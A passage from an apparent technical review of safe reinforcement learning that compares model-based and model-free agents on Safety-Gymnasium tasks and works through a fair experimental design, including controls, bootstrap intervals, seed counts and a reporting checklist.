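| CMBPO and PPO-Lagrangian, walls | 10 to 20 times fewer | 23 times lower | About 0.4 to 0.9 times |
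| LAMBDA and PPO-Lagrangian, average of six tasks | Equal | 1.1 times higher | 1.1 times |
| SPOWL and PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2, PointGoal1 | Equal | 1.7 times lower | 0.6 times |

The shorter run partly explains the higher cost rate, because agents are usually most dangerous early in training. A run of 450,000 steps is mostly early learning, while a run of 2 million also includes a long period near the cost limit. If training stops once the agent is good enough, total cost is the right measure and MBPPO-Lagrangian does better, although its individual actions during training were not safer.

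SPOWL is the clearest case of a lower cost rate after the same number of steps. On five of seven tasks in Latyshev and colleagues' results, SPOWL had a lower cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2. On the other two, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward.

### Comparing agents by total violations

Thomas and colleagues avoided choosing a stopping point by plotting each agent's return against its total violations so far, averaged over five runs. Readers can compare the agents' returns at any number of violations. SMBPO reached returns similar to or better than those of the model-free agents, with far fewer violations. The plots don't show how many environment steps or how much computation each agent used.

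SMBPO's advantage may depend partly on how far ahead each agent could look. SMBPO calculates its penalty C from the highest and lowest rewards, r_max and r_min:

C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γ^H − r_max

H is the largest number of steps between an irrecoverable state and the violation that follows. The penalty C has to outweigh H steps of the highest reward, so that heading for a violation is always worse than staying safe at the lowest reward. With rewards from 0 to 5, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C has to exceed about 0.53. Such a small penalty is enough because SMBPO treats a violation as if the penalty repeated at every step forever, for a discounted total of about −53.

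The baselines used a critic that predicted danger with a much lower discount factor, between 0.5 and 0.7, and treated an action as risky if the prediction exceeded a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4. On the Hopper task the chosen values were 0.6 and 0.3. With standard discounting, a certain fall two steps ahead has a predicted risk of 0.6² = 0.36, which exceeds the threshold, but a certain fall three steps ahead has a predicted risk of only 0.22. Even with the settings that looked furthest ahead among those Thomas and colleagues tried, 0.7 and 0.2, the critic would detect a certain fall at most four steps ahead, while SMBPO simulated 10 steps. A baseline with a higher discount factor would show whether SMBPO's advantage came from its world model or from looking further ahead.

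### A world model doesn't make an agent safe

Four of the papers include an agent that has a world model but no safety mechanism. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, this agent was MBPO, which is SMBPO with a penalty of zero. MBPO learned quickly but caused more violations than SMBPO. Both agents use the same networks and the same procedure for training on imagined data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the penalty very well. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the world model, because both agents have one.

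In a similar comparison, As and colleagues removed the cost term from LAMBDA's policy training. On PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, LAMBDA earned about as much reward as this unsafe version while staying within the cost limit.

Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer's background-planning variant with DreamerV3, the unconstrained agent it extends. The tasks included a racing game, where each step with a skidding wheel adds a cost of 1, and a track with barriers. Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with TD-MPC2, from which it takes its world-model design.

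| Task | Without a safety mechanism: reward | Cost | With a safety mechanism: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing (DreamerV3, SafeDreamer) | 775.1 | 580.1 | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne (DreamerV3, SafeDreamer) | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| PointGoal1 (TD-MPC2, SPOWL) | 27.5 | 52.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| PointButton1 (TD-MPC2, SPOWL) | 33.4 | 103.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| AntGoal1 (TD-MPC2, SPOWL) | 61.0 | 70.9 | 38.9 | 2.0 |

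Safety barely reduced reward on Car-Racing and PointGoal1, but it reduced SPOWL's reward by 70% on PointButton1, where the obstacles move. TD-MPC2 was more dangerous during training than the model-free safe agents. On PointGoal1 its cost rate was 0.052, compared with 0.036 for PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 25. So world models alone don't explain the low costs of SafeDreamer and SPOWL.

### SafeDreamer's 94.3% reduction in cost

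Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer's background-planning variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. The figure covers five tasks with camera images after 2 million steps, with five runs each. LAMBDA is also model-based, so this result can't show that model-based agents are safer than model-free ones. The model-free baselines appear on only two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyCarGoal1, both with sensor readings.

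SafeDreamer and LAMBDA are fairly well matched in training. Over 2 million steps, LAMBDA takes 200,000 gradient steps, at 100 updates per episode, while SafeDreamer takes either 250,000 or 1 million, depending on how its code counts repeated actions. LAMBDA trains on more imagined data, about 24 billion transitions compared with 4 billion or 15 billion for SafeDreamer, because each of its updates uses five versions of the world model. More imagined data therefore can't explain SafeDreamer's lower cost.

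Different settings might explain some of it. LAMBDA's developers used a cost limit of 25 and an action repeat of 2, while Huang and colleagues list a limit of 2 and a repeat of 4. They describe no retuning of LAMBDA for the new limit. A lower limit usually reduces cost, but an agent designed for a limit of 25 may need retuning to get close to 2.

The 94.3% reduction may apply only to the cost above the limit. Huang and colleagues normalized their results following Ray and colleagues, whose method counts only that excess, according to LAMBDA's developers. If LAMBDA had a cost of 20 and the limit were 2, the excess would be 18. Cutting that excess by 94.3% would leave a total cost of about 3, which is 85% lower than LAMBDA's. SafeDreamer would still be much safer, but the exact percentage would depend on the limit.

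The SafeDreamer paper makes one more comparison with a model-free agent, on the driving simulator MetaDrive. SafeDreamer reached its destination in all 10 test drives at an average cost of 2.2, while a version of PPO with a modified reward arrived 72% of the time at a cost of 14.1. SafeDreamer had trained for 4 million steps on the same road, but the paper doesn't give PPO's training time.

### Why SafeDreamer did worse in a later test

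Two years after the SafeDreamer paper, Latyshev and colleagues ran SafeDreamer for 5 million steps on seven tasks with sensor readings. SafeDreamer had nearly zero cost and high reward in the original paper, but in the new test it usually had low cost and often had low reward. The last two columns show the model-free agent with the highest reward on each task. These agents include CVPO, which is off-policy.

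| Task | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost | Highest model-free reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 19.2 (CPO) | 31.0 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 | 0 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 (CPO) | 26.1 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 10.4 (CVPO) | 25.8 |
| PointButton1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 10.1 (CVPO) | 53.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 | 0 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 21.6 (CPO) | 25.6 |
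| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 | 0 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 0 (all) | 0 to 21.8 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 | 0 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 5.1 (PPO-Lagrangian) | 23.6 |

The two papers agree more than they first appear to. Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer beat PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2 on the two sensor-based tasks they tested, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. In the later test, SafeDreamer again had more reward and less cost than this version of PPO-Lagrangian on both tasks. On PointGoal2 and PointPush1, it beat every model-free agent on both measures. Nearly all the model-free agents that earned more reward than SafeDreamer had a cost limit of 25, and most of those exceeded it.

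The results differ mainly on how well SafeDreamer does in absolute terms. In the later test, its cost on PointGoal1 was 10.3, well above the limit of 2, and Huang and colleagues' own rule ranks any agent that misses the limit below every agent that meets it. Too little training can't be the reason, because the later test used 5 million steps and the original results used 2 million.

One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues altered the sensor readings to suit the world model. Latyshev and colleagues describe their readings as coming from body sensors and lidar, and mention no such change. SafeDreamer calculates cost from reconstructed readings, so a small error in a distance could make a safe position look dangerous or hide a real hazard. The cost formula also depends on how the readings represent distance.

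An unsuitable cost limit could also produce these results. Huang and colleagues avoided combining a limit of 0 with the learned cost model, because the planner could then reject every action sequence. Such an agent would have almost no cost and little reward, as SafeDreamer did on PointGoal2, PointButton1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. The later paper doesn't report SafeDreamer's limit or how cost was calculated, so this explanation is a guess. It also doesn't account for the results on PointGoal1 and PointPush1, where the average costs were higher and varied widely between runs.

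The later paper doesn't specify which SafeDreamer variant it used, although the variants performed differently on the button and push tasks in the original paper. SafeDreamer's developers recommend retuning the multiplier settings for new tasks, but the later paper doesn't describe any retuning.

The original paper used only the Point, Car and Racecar robots in Safety-Gymnasium, so the poor results on DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1 don't contradict it. A software limitation also kept SafeDreamer from collecting data on AntGoal1. For DoggoGoal1, Latyshev and colleagues suggest that Dreamer-style agents perform poorly on robots with many joints.

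The easiest way to resolve the disagreement would be to run SafeDreamer's published code on PointGoal1 with both versions of the sensor readings, and with cost limits of 0 and 2. If reward rises sharply with the modified readings, the original result depended on the modification. If reward instead changes sharply with the cost limit, the later test probably used unsuitable settings.

### DoggoGoal1 in three papers

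DoggoGoal1 is a useful test because the robot has to learn to walk before it can reach a goal, and because three of the papers report results on it for both model-based and model-free agents.

| Source of the results | PPO-Lagrangian reward | Model-based agent's reward | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayant and Bhatnagar | 1.6 | −0.7 (MBPPO-Lagrangian) | Until convergence |
| As and colleagues | About −1.0 | 5.9 (LAMBDA) | 2 million |
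| Latyshev and colleagues | 0 | 1.1 (SafeDreamer), 19.0 (SPOWL) | 5 million |

The papers used different inputs and versions of the benchmark, so small differences between rows mean little. But the model-based agents' results range from complete failure to 19.0, a much wider spread than that of the PPO-Lagrangian results. Whether a world model helps here seems to depend on which one is used.

MBPPO-Lagrangian finished behind its model-free counterpart, but neither agent learned the task when judged against unconstrained PPO, which earned 21.3. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that a safe agent explores less, so its world model learns from a narrower range of data. They found this problem was worse for robots like Doggo.

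The SPOWL paper's text contradicts its results table on DoggoGoal1. Latyshev and colleagues write that model-free agents learn successfully on DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1 while SafeDreamer stagnates. But in the table, every model-free safe agent has a reward of 0 on DoggoGoal1, and SafeDreamer has 1.1. The statement is closer to the truth for AntGoal1, where PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 scored 5.1 and CVPO scored 4.3, though both are low compared with SPOWL's 38.9. The table is better evidence than the text, so the paper is not good evidence that model-free safe agents can learn DoggoGoal1.

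### Which conclusions depend on an unmatched budget

The most consistent result is that a model-based safe agent can reach a given reward in fewer environment steps than PPO-Lagrangian or CPO. CMBPO, MBPPO-Lagrangian, LAMBDA and SPOWL all support this on most of the tasks in their papers. The exceptions are mostly tasks where the world model was hard to learn or the camera couldn't see the goal. Testing this claim only requires comparing agents at equal environment steps or counting the environment steps each one needs, so the missing figures for gradient steps and running time don't undermine it.

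The reduction in total violations is also well supported for agents that stop training once they are good enough. But after an equal number of training steps, LAMBDA did not have fewer total violations than PPO-Lagrangian.

The papers give much weaker support for the claim that the learned model itself causes these gains. The model-based agents may have taken more gradient steps, and none of the six papers ran its own learner without imagined data for the same number of steps. CMBPO comes close, because its learner, CPO, is also one of its baselines. But CPO can't use old data, and the paper doesn't report the baseline's network sizes.

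The choice of baselines matters too. Most of the model-free agents in these papers are on-policy. Latyshev and colleagues also included the off-policy agent CVPO, which earned more than twice the reward of PPO-Lagrangian on PointPush1 and PointButton1 under the same cost limit of 25. On PointButton1, CVPO matched SPOWL's reward but incurred 10 times the cost.

The 2026 comparisons from earlier sections suggest that stronger baselines could narrow the gap further, although none of those comparisons had a cost limit. MR.Q beat the model-based agent Newt. Chang and colleagues found that search usually made MR.Q worse until they changed its critics, and Hamed and colleagues found that PPO often needed less running time than TD-MPC2. A safe version of MR.Q, with a cost critic and a multiplier, would be a much harder baseline for SPOWL to beat than PPO-Lagrangian.

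## A complete comparison worked through with numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a learned world model lowers violations at equal reward. The published papers don't settle this because none included a full no-model control. The experiment below includes one and several other agents, all run on SafetyPointGoal1 with sensor readings as inputs.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) lists the robot's 60 inputs on this task: 12 readings from its own body and 16 from each of three lidars, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vases. The robot has two actions, driving and turning, and has to avoid eight hazards over 1,000 steps.

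### Seven agents, one change at a time

| Agent | Change from the row above | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | None; runs as published | Whether the code reproduces a known result |
| Standard SAC-Lagrangian | Learns off-policy from stored data | Reuse of data |
| Large SAC-Lagrangian | Adds an encoder and larger, normalized critics | Network size |
| No-model control | Takes ten gradient steps per environment step instead of one | Number of gradient steps |
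| Representation-only control | Trains a world model but never imagines or searches with it | Learning to predict |
| Background planner | Replaces half of each batch with imagined transitions | Imagined data |
| Search planner | Searches in the world model before each action | Decision-time planning |

From the large SAC-Lagrangian agent onwards, every agent has the same encoder, policy and critics. The encoder turns the 60 readings into a summary of 128 numbers, which the policy and critics take as input. Each agent has two reward critics and two cost critics, so it can use the lower of its two reward estimates and the higher of its two cost estimates. The world model predicts the next summary, the reward and the cost. It must learn what is unsafe from the agent's own data, because no agent receives a rule for recognizing danger.

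The encoder has one hidden layer of 256 units, the policy has two of 256, and each critic and the world model have two of 512. That gives 48,512 weights in the encoder, 99,844 in the policy, 330,241 in each critic and 396,418 in the world model.

The last step replaces background planning with search. When As and colleagues made a similar change to LAMBDA, replacing its trained policy with a search in the same world model, performance fell considerably. They attribute the drop to the search having no critics, which made it short-sighted. The search planner here therefore keeps the background planner's critics and uses them to value the end of each candidate sequence. It also keeps the trained policy, which proposes 25 of the 500 sequences in each round.

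| Agent | Trainable weights | Gradient steps per environment step (policy and critics) | Imagined transitions per environment step | World-model steps per decision | Operations per million environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24,452 | Up to 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 × 10¹² |
| Standard SAC-Lagrangian | 411,144 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Large SAC-Lagrangian | 1,469,320 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |
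| No-model control | 1,469,320 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Representation-only control | 1,865,738 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Background planner | 1,865,738 | 10 | 1,280 | 0 | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Search planner | 1,865,738 | 10 | 1,280 | 45,000 | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ |

Every agent has 20 independent training runs, each with a different seed. The SAC-based agents train on batches of 256 and choose a new action at every environment step. The world model takes one gradient step per environment step. For each environment step, the background planner generates 256 imagined rollouts of 5 steps, or 1,280 transitions. Its ten batches contain 128 imagined transitions each, so it uses as many as it generates.

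The operation counts come from the earlier formula and include the slowly updated copies of the critics and the gradients that pass through the critics to the policy. Without search, nearly all the computation goes to the critics and policy. Training the world model adds only about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations and imagining transitions adds 1.3 × 10¹⁵, so the background planner and its two closest controls use the same amount of computation to within 5%. Search adds about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, which doubles the total.

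### What PPO-Lagrangian is for

PPO-Lagrangian runs for 10 million steps with its published settings. If its average reward and cost are far from the 12.96 and 25.80 that OmniSafe reports, something in the set-up is probably wrong. PPO-Lagrangian is not part of the main test because it updates λ once per 20,000-step cycle, which is only 50 times in the first million steps.

The published results for the two kinds of agent don't support a comparison, even though both tables come from the same library. OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* reports that SafeLOOP, a planner, earned 22.94 on SafetyPointGoal1 at a cost of 0.04 after only 1 million steps. Next to PPO-Lagrangian's result, that looks like a large advantage for the world model, but the planner had a cost limit of 1 instead of 25, and the script that produces the results loads a separate "modelbased" version of the task.

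### The analysis, fixed in advance

The researcher writes down a three-part analysis plan before the final runs, so that the results can't influence the choice of measure.

1. Reward among runs that meet the cost limit. Each agent's final policy runs for 128 episodes without further learning. The researcher reports how many of the 20 runs have an average cost of 25 or less, and the average reward of those runs.
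2. Cumulative cost at equal environment steps. This is all the cost from the first random action to step 1,000,000, for all 20 runs, whether or not they meet the limit.
3. Both measures again at equal computation. With the background planner's 4.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, the large SAC-Lagrangian agent can take about 10.5 million environment steps and the search planner about 505,000.

The number of runs that meet the limit matters as much as their reward. An agent that averages a reward of 24 over the 3 runs that met the limit is worse than one that averages 20 over 18 such runs.

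The number of test episodes matters because a run whose average cost is near the limit can pass or fail by luck. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, an average over 10 episodes, the number Huang and colleagues used, has a standard error of about 9.5. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a study of model-free safe agents on a fast new benchmark, used 128 episodes, which would reduce the standard error to about 2.7.

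The plan also has to say which policy to test. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that some papers reported an agent's best score during training, while others reported its final score. On one Atari benchmark, this choice changed scores by more than the real difference between the agents. In safe reinforcement learning, reporting the best score would also hide a policy that later became dangerous.

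Tomilin and colleagues measure harm during training by averaging only the cost above the limit. An agent that always has a cost of 24 per episode scores zero because it is within the limit. This measure is suitable for showing that an agent stays within the limit, but showing that it commits fewer violations requires the total cost.

The main test compares the background planner's cumulative cost with that of the no-model control and the representation-only control. "Equal reward" here means that the planner's reward is at most 2 points below each control's, and the whole confidence interval for the difference (planner minus control) must lie above −2. Two points is about 8% of unconstrained PPO's reward on this task.

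In the third part, PPO-Lagrangian still trains for 10 million steps. Its networks are so small that an equal amount of computation would allow 7.8 billion steps, which would take more than five weeks per run at the speed Jayant and Bhatnagar measured.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much an average might change if the researcher repeated the experiment with new seeds. For the main test, it works as follows:

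1. For each seed number, subtract the control's cumulative cost from the planner's. This gives 20 differences.
2. Draw 20 of these differences at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. Take the average.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages.
4. For a 95% interval, cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

If the interval lies entirely below zero, the planner had reliably lower cost. But two main comparisons give two chances of a false result. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. Each interval must then be a 97.5% interval, so step 4 cuts off 1.25% at each end.

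Subtracting results seed by seed helps only if runs with the same seed have something in common. Networks of different sizes draw different amounts of random numbers at initialization, so if the agent and environment share a generator, the same seed can produce different room layouts. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving each its own generator. Every agent with seed 7 then faces the same sequence of layouts. The representation-only control and the two planners can also start from identical weights, because their networks are the same. If pairing gives the two agents' results a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many seeds as an unpaired one.

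The bootstrap can't make up for a very small number of runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained agents at least 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and checked how often bootstrap intervals contained the right answer. Intervals from 10 runs per game worked well, but those from 3 runs were too narrow. They also warn that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs, as in this comparison.

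### The interquartile mean, and what it hides

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for combining scores across many tasks, since one unusual score can distort an ordinary mean. It also uses more of the data than the median, so researchers can detect the same improvement with fewer runs.

For violations on a single task, however, the unusual run may be the most important one. Suppose eight runs had these cumulative costs, in thousands (the numbers are invented):

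28, 30, 31, 31, 33, 34, 36, 137

The mean is 45 and the interquartile mean is about 32. The interquartile mean describes a typical run better, but it leaves out the run in which the robot caused about four times as much harm as usual. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection. On nearly every task in its experiments, DQN occasionally failed completely, and the interquartile mean would have removed those failures from the results.

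The main test should therefore use the ordinary mean for cumulative cost, and the report should show every run, including the worst. The interquartile mean is a reasonable addition for reward, or for both reward and cost if the researcher later adds more tasks.

### How many seeds?

The number of seeds depends on the size of the difference to detect, Δ, and on how much results vary between seeds, measured by their standard deviation σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 95% interval, each agent needs about:

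seeds = 15.7 × (σ ÷ Δ)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, gives an example with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point improvement then takes 16 seeds per agent, a 3-point improvement takes 44, and a 2-point improvement takes about 99. The number of seeds needed quadruples when the difference is halved.

For the main test, suppose the no-model control accumulates a cost of 40,000 over a million steps, with a standard deviation of 10,000 between seeds. With 97.5% intervals, the factor of 15.7 rises to about 19, so 20 seeds are just enough to detect a reduction of 10,000, or 25%. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 120 seeds without pairing. A few pilot runs should be used to measure the standard deviation of the cost, which is only assumed here, and to check how much the reward varies between seeds. If the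 reward varies by 3 points or more, 20 seeds will often be too few to establish that the difference in reward lies above −2.

The most relevant measurements of this variation come from Tomilin and colleagues, who trained eight model-free agents, seven of them safe, with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on their version of the Point robot's goal task, but still about 30% on three harder tasks. Their agents trained for 500 million steps, so results after 1 million steps may vary more.

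They also found two tasks where three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. So a narrow interval from three seeds is not a good reason to stop adding seeds.

Detecting rare failures takes many more seeds. If 5% of training runs go badly wrong, there is a 60% chance that 10 seeds include no such run, and a 36% chance with 20 seeds. It takes 59 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds per agent and calculated that even if an event never occurs in 50 runs, its true probability could be as high as 7.1%. With 20 runs, the same calculation gives 16%.

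Showing that one agent fails less often than another is harder still. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%, a researcher would need roughly 280 seeds for each agent. Running more test episodes can't make up for too few seeds, because all the episodes from one training run use the same policy. This experiment can support a claim about average violations but not one about rare disasters.

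### The total bill

The final runs take about 510 million environment steps, including the longer runs of the large SAC-Lagrangian agent, and about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The earlier tuning rule gives each of the six agents other than PPO-Lagrangian 25 tuning trials of a million steps. Those 150 trials take another 5.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than the final runs. At a cost rate of 0.04, they would include about 6 million unsafe steps.

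The trials should cover ordinary settings as well as safety settings, because Tomilin and colleagues found that reward depended much more on the ordinary ones. When they lowered PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of three safe agents on a pushing task rose from 25–34 to about 81, and the three overtook an agent that had been ahead of them.

The whole experiment would take very roughly 1,000 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on one GPU. This assumes that 10 million gradient steps take about three hours, as in Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's experiments, and that each search takes 27 milliseconds, as in Goh and colleagues' measurements.

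### Three invented outcomes

All the results in this table are invented. Each cell gives average reward, then cumulative cost. We assume nearly all runs meet the cost limit.

| Agent | The gap vanishes at matched updates | The gap survives every control | The ranking reverses at equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large SAC-Lagrangian, 1 million steps | 15; 41,000 | 18; 41,000 | 18; 41,000 |
| No-model control | 19; 27,000 | 18; 36,000 | 18; 36,000 |
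| Representation-only control | 19; 26,000 | 18; 32,000 | 18; 32,000 |
| Background planner | 19; 26,000 | 19; 20,000 | 19; 20,000 |
| Large SAC-Lagrangian, 10.5 million steps | 19; 260,000 | 18; 250,000 | 24; 240,000 |

If the gap vanishes at matched updates, a paper that compared only the background planner with the large SAC-Lagrangian agent would wrongly attribute the planner's 37% reduction in violations to the world model. The no-model control achieves nearly the same reduction with ten gradient steps per environment step. The author could claim that more gradient steps made this learner safer and that the experiment showed no additional benefit from the world model.

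If the interval for the difference in violations between the planner and the no-model control ran from −6,000 to 4,000, the author couldn't claim that the world model has no effect, because it might still prevent up to 22% of the control's violations. Younger's study of planners on this task is worded carefully. In its main comparison, the new planner had fewer violations than planners that drew 128 times as many samples in the same running time, but Younger states that the difference wasn't significant.

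If the gap remains under every control, the author can make the original claim for this task and this learner. The controls also show that, of the 16,000 violations the planner avoids compared with the no-model control, learning to predict accounts for about 4,000 and imagined data for about 12,000. If the interval for the imagined-data figure runs from 7,000 to 17,000, the author can say that imagined data prevented between 22% and 53% of the representation-only control's violations.

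The representation-only control trains on 2,560 real examples per environment step, while the planner trains on only 1,280, so the control might have overfitted to its stored data. Another run of the control with five gradient steps per environment step would give both agents the same number of real examples and make this result stronger. Even then, the result would apply to one simple robot and might differ on other tasks.

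If the ranking reverses at equal computation, the planner is still safer for the same number of environment steps. With the planner's computation, the large SAC-Lagrangian agent can take 10.5 million steps and reach a reward of 24 instead of 19, but it accumulates 12 times as much cost during training. The author could claim that the world model reduces harm when the agent learns in the real world. For a team that trains only in a simulator with fixed computation, the model-free agent would be better. The abstract should include both results, because a reader who sees only one could choose the wrong agent.

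### A reporting checklist

- The exact claim, the budget held equal to test it, and any changes to the plan after the final runs began
- The number of weights in each network, and which networks the agent needs in order to act
- Gradient steps per environment step for each network, with batch sizes and the share of real data
- Imagined transitions per environment step, and planning samples, iterations and horizon for any search
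- Training and evaluation cost limits, inputs, action repeat, and any safety rule the agent receives
- The number of tuning trials for each agent, the settings they covered and the cost they accumulated
- Final reward and cost, the number of runs that met the limit, and cumulative cost from the first random action
- Results for every seed, with intervals for the differences between agents
- Total operations, running time and hardware

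### A cheaper version for a small laboratory

A laboratory with one GPU can keep only the no-model control, the representation-only control and the background planner, which are the agents in the main test. With 10 seeds and 500,000 environment steps each, the final runs take about 45 GPU-hours.

To reduce tuning time, the laboratory can put its own agent at a disadvantage, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests when a fully fair comparison would take too much computation. The laboratory tunes only the no-model control, in 25 trials that take about 38 hours, and uses the control's best settings for the other two agents. If the planner still has fewer violations, better tuning can't be the reason. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the planner might have needed different settings. The whole experiment takes about three and a half days.

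The smaller experiment can detect only large effects. If the standard deviation is again a quarter of the mean, 10 seeds can detect reductions of about 35% or more, or about 24% or more if pairing gives a correlation of 0.5. The experiment also can't show what happens at equal computation with a lower update ratio, or whether search helps.

A faster simulator wouldn't save much time here, because simulating 500,000 steps takes only three or four minutes at the speed Jayant and Bhatnagar measured, while the gradient steps take about an hour and a half. CRAX runs the simulation on a GPU and reaches about a million steps per second on its Point goal task, and across the three tasks tested it runs at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. It is more useful for model-free agents that need hundreds of millions of steps. Tomilin and colleagues didn't test any model-based agents on CRAX,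 and they made its goal task harder than the original, so its scores aren't comparable with those from SafetyPointGoal1.
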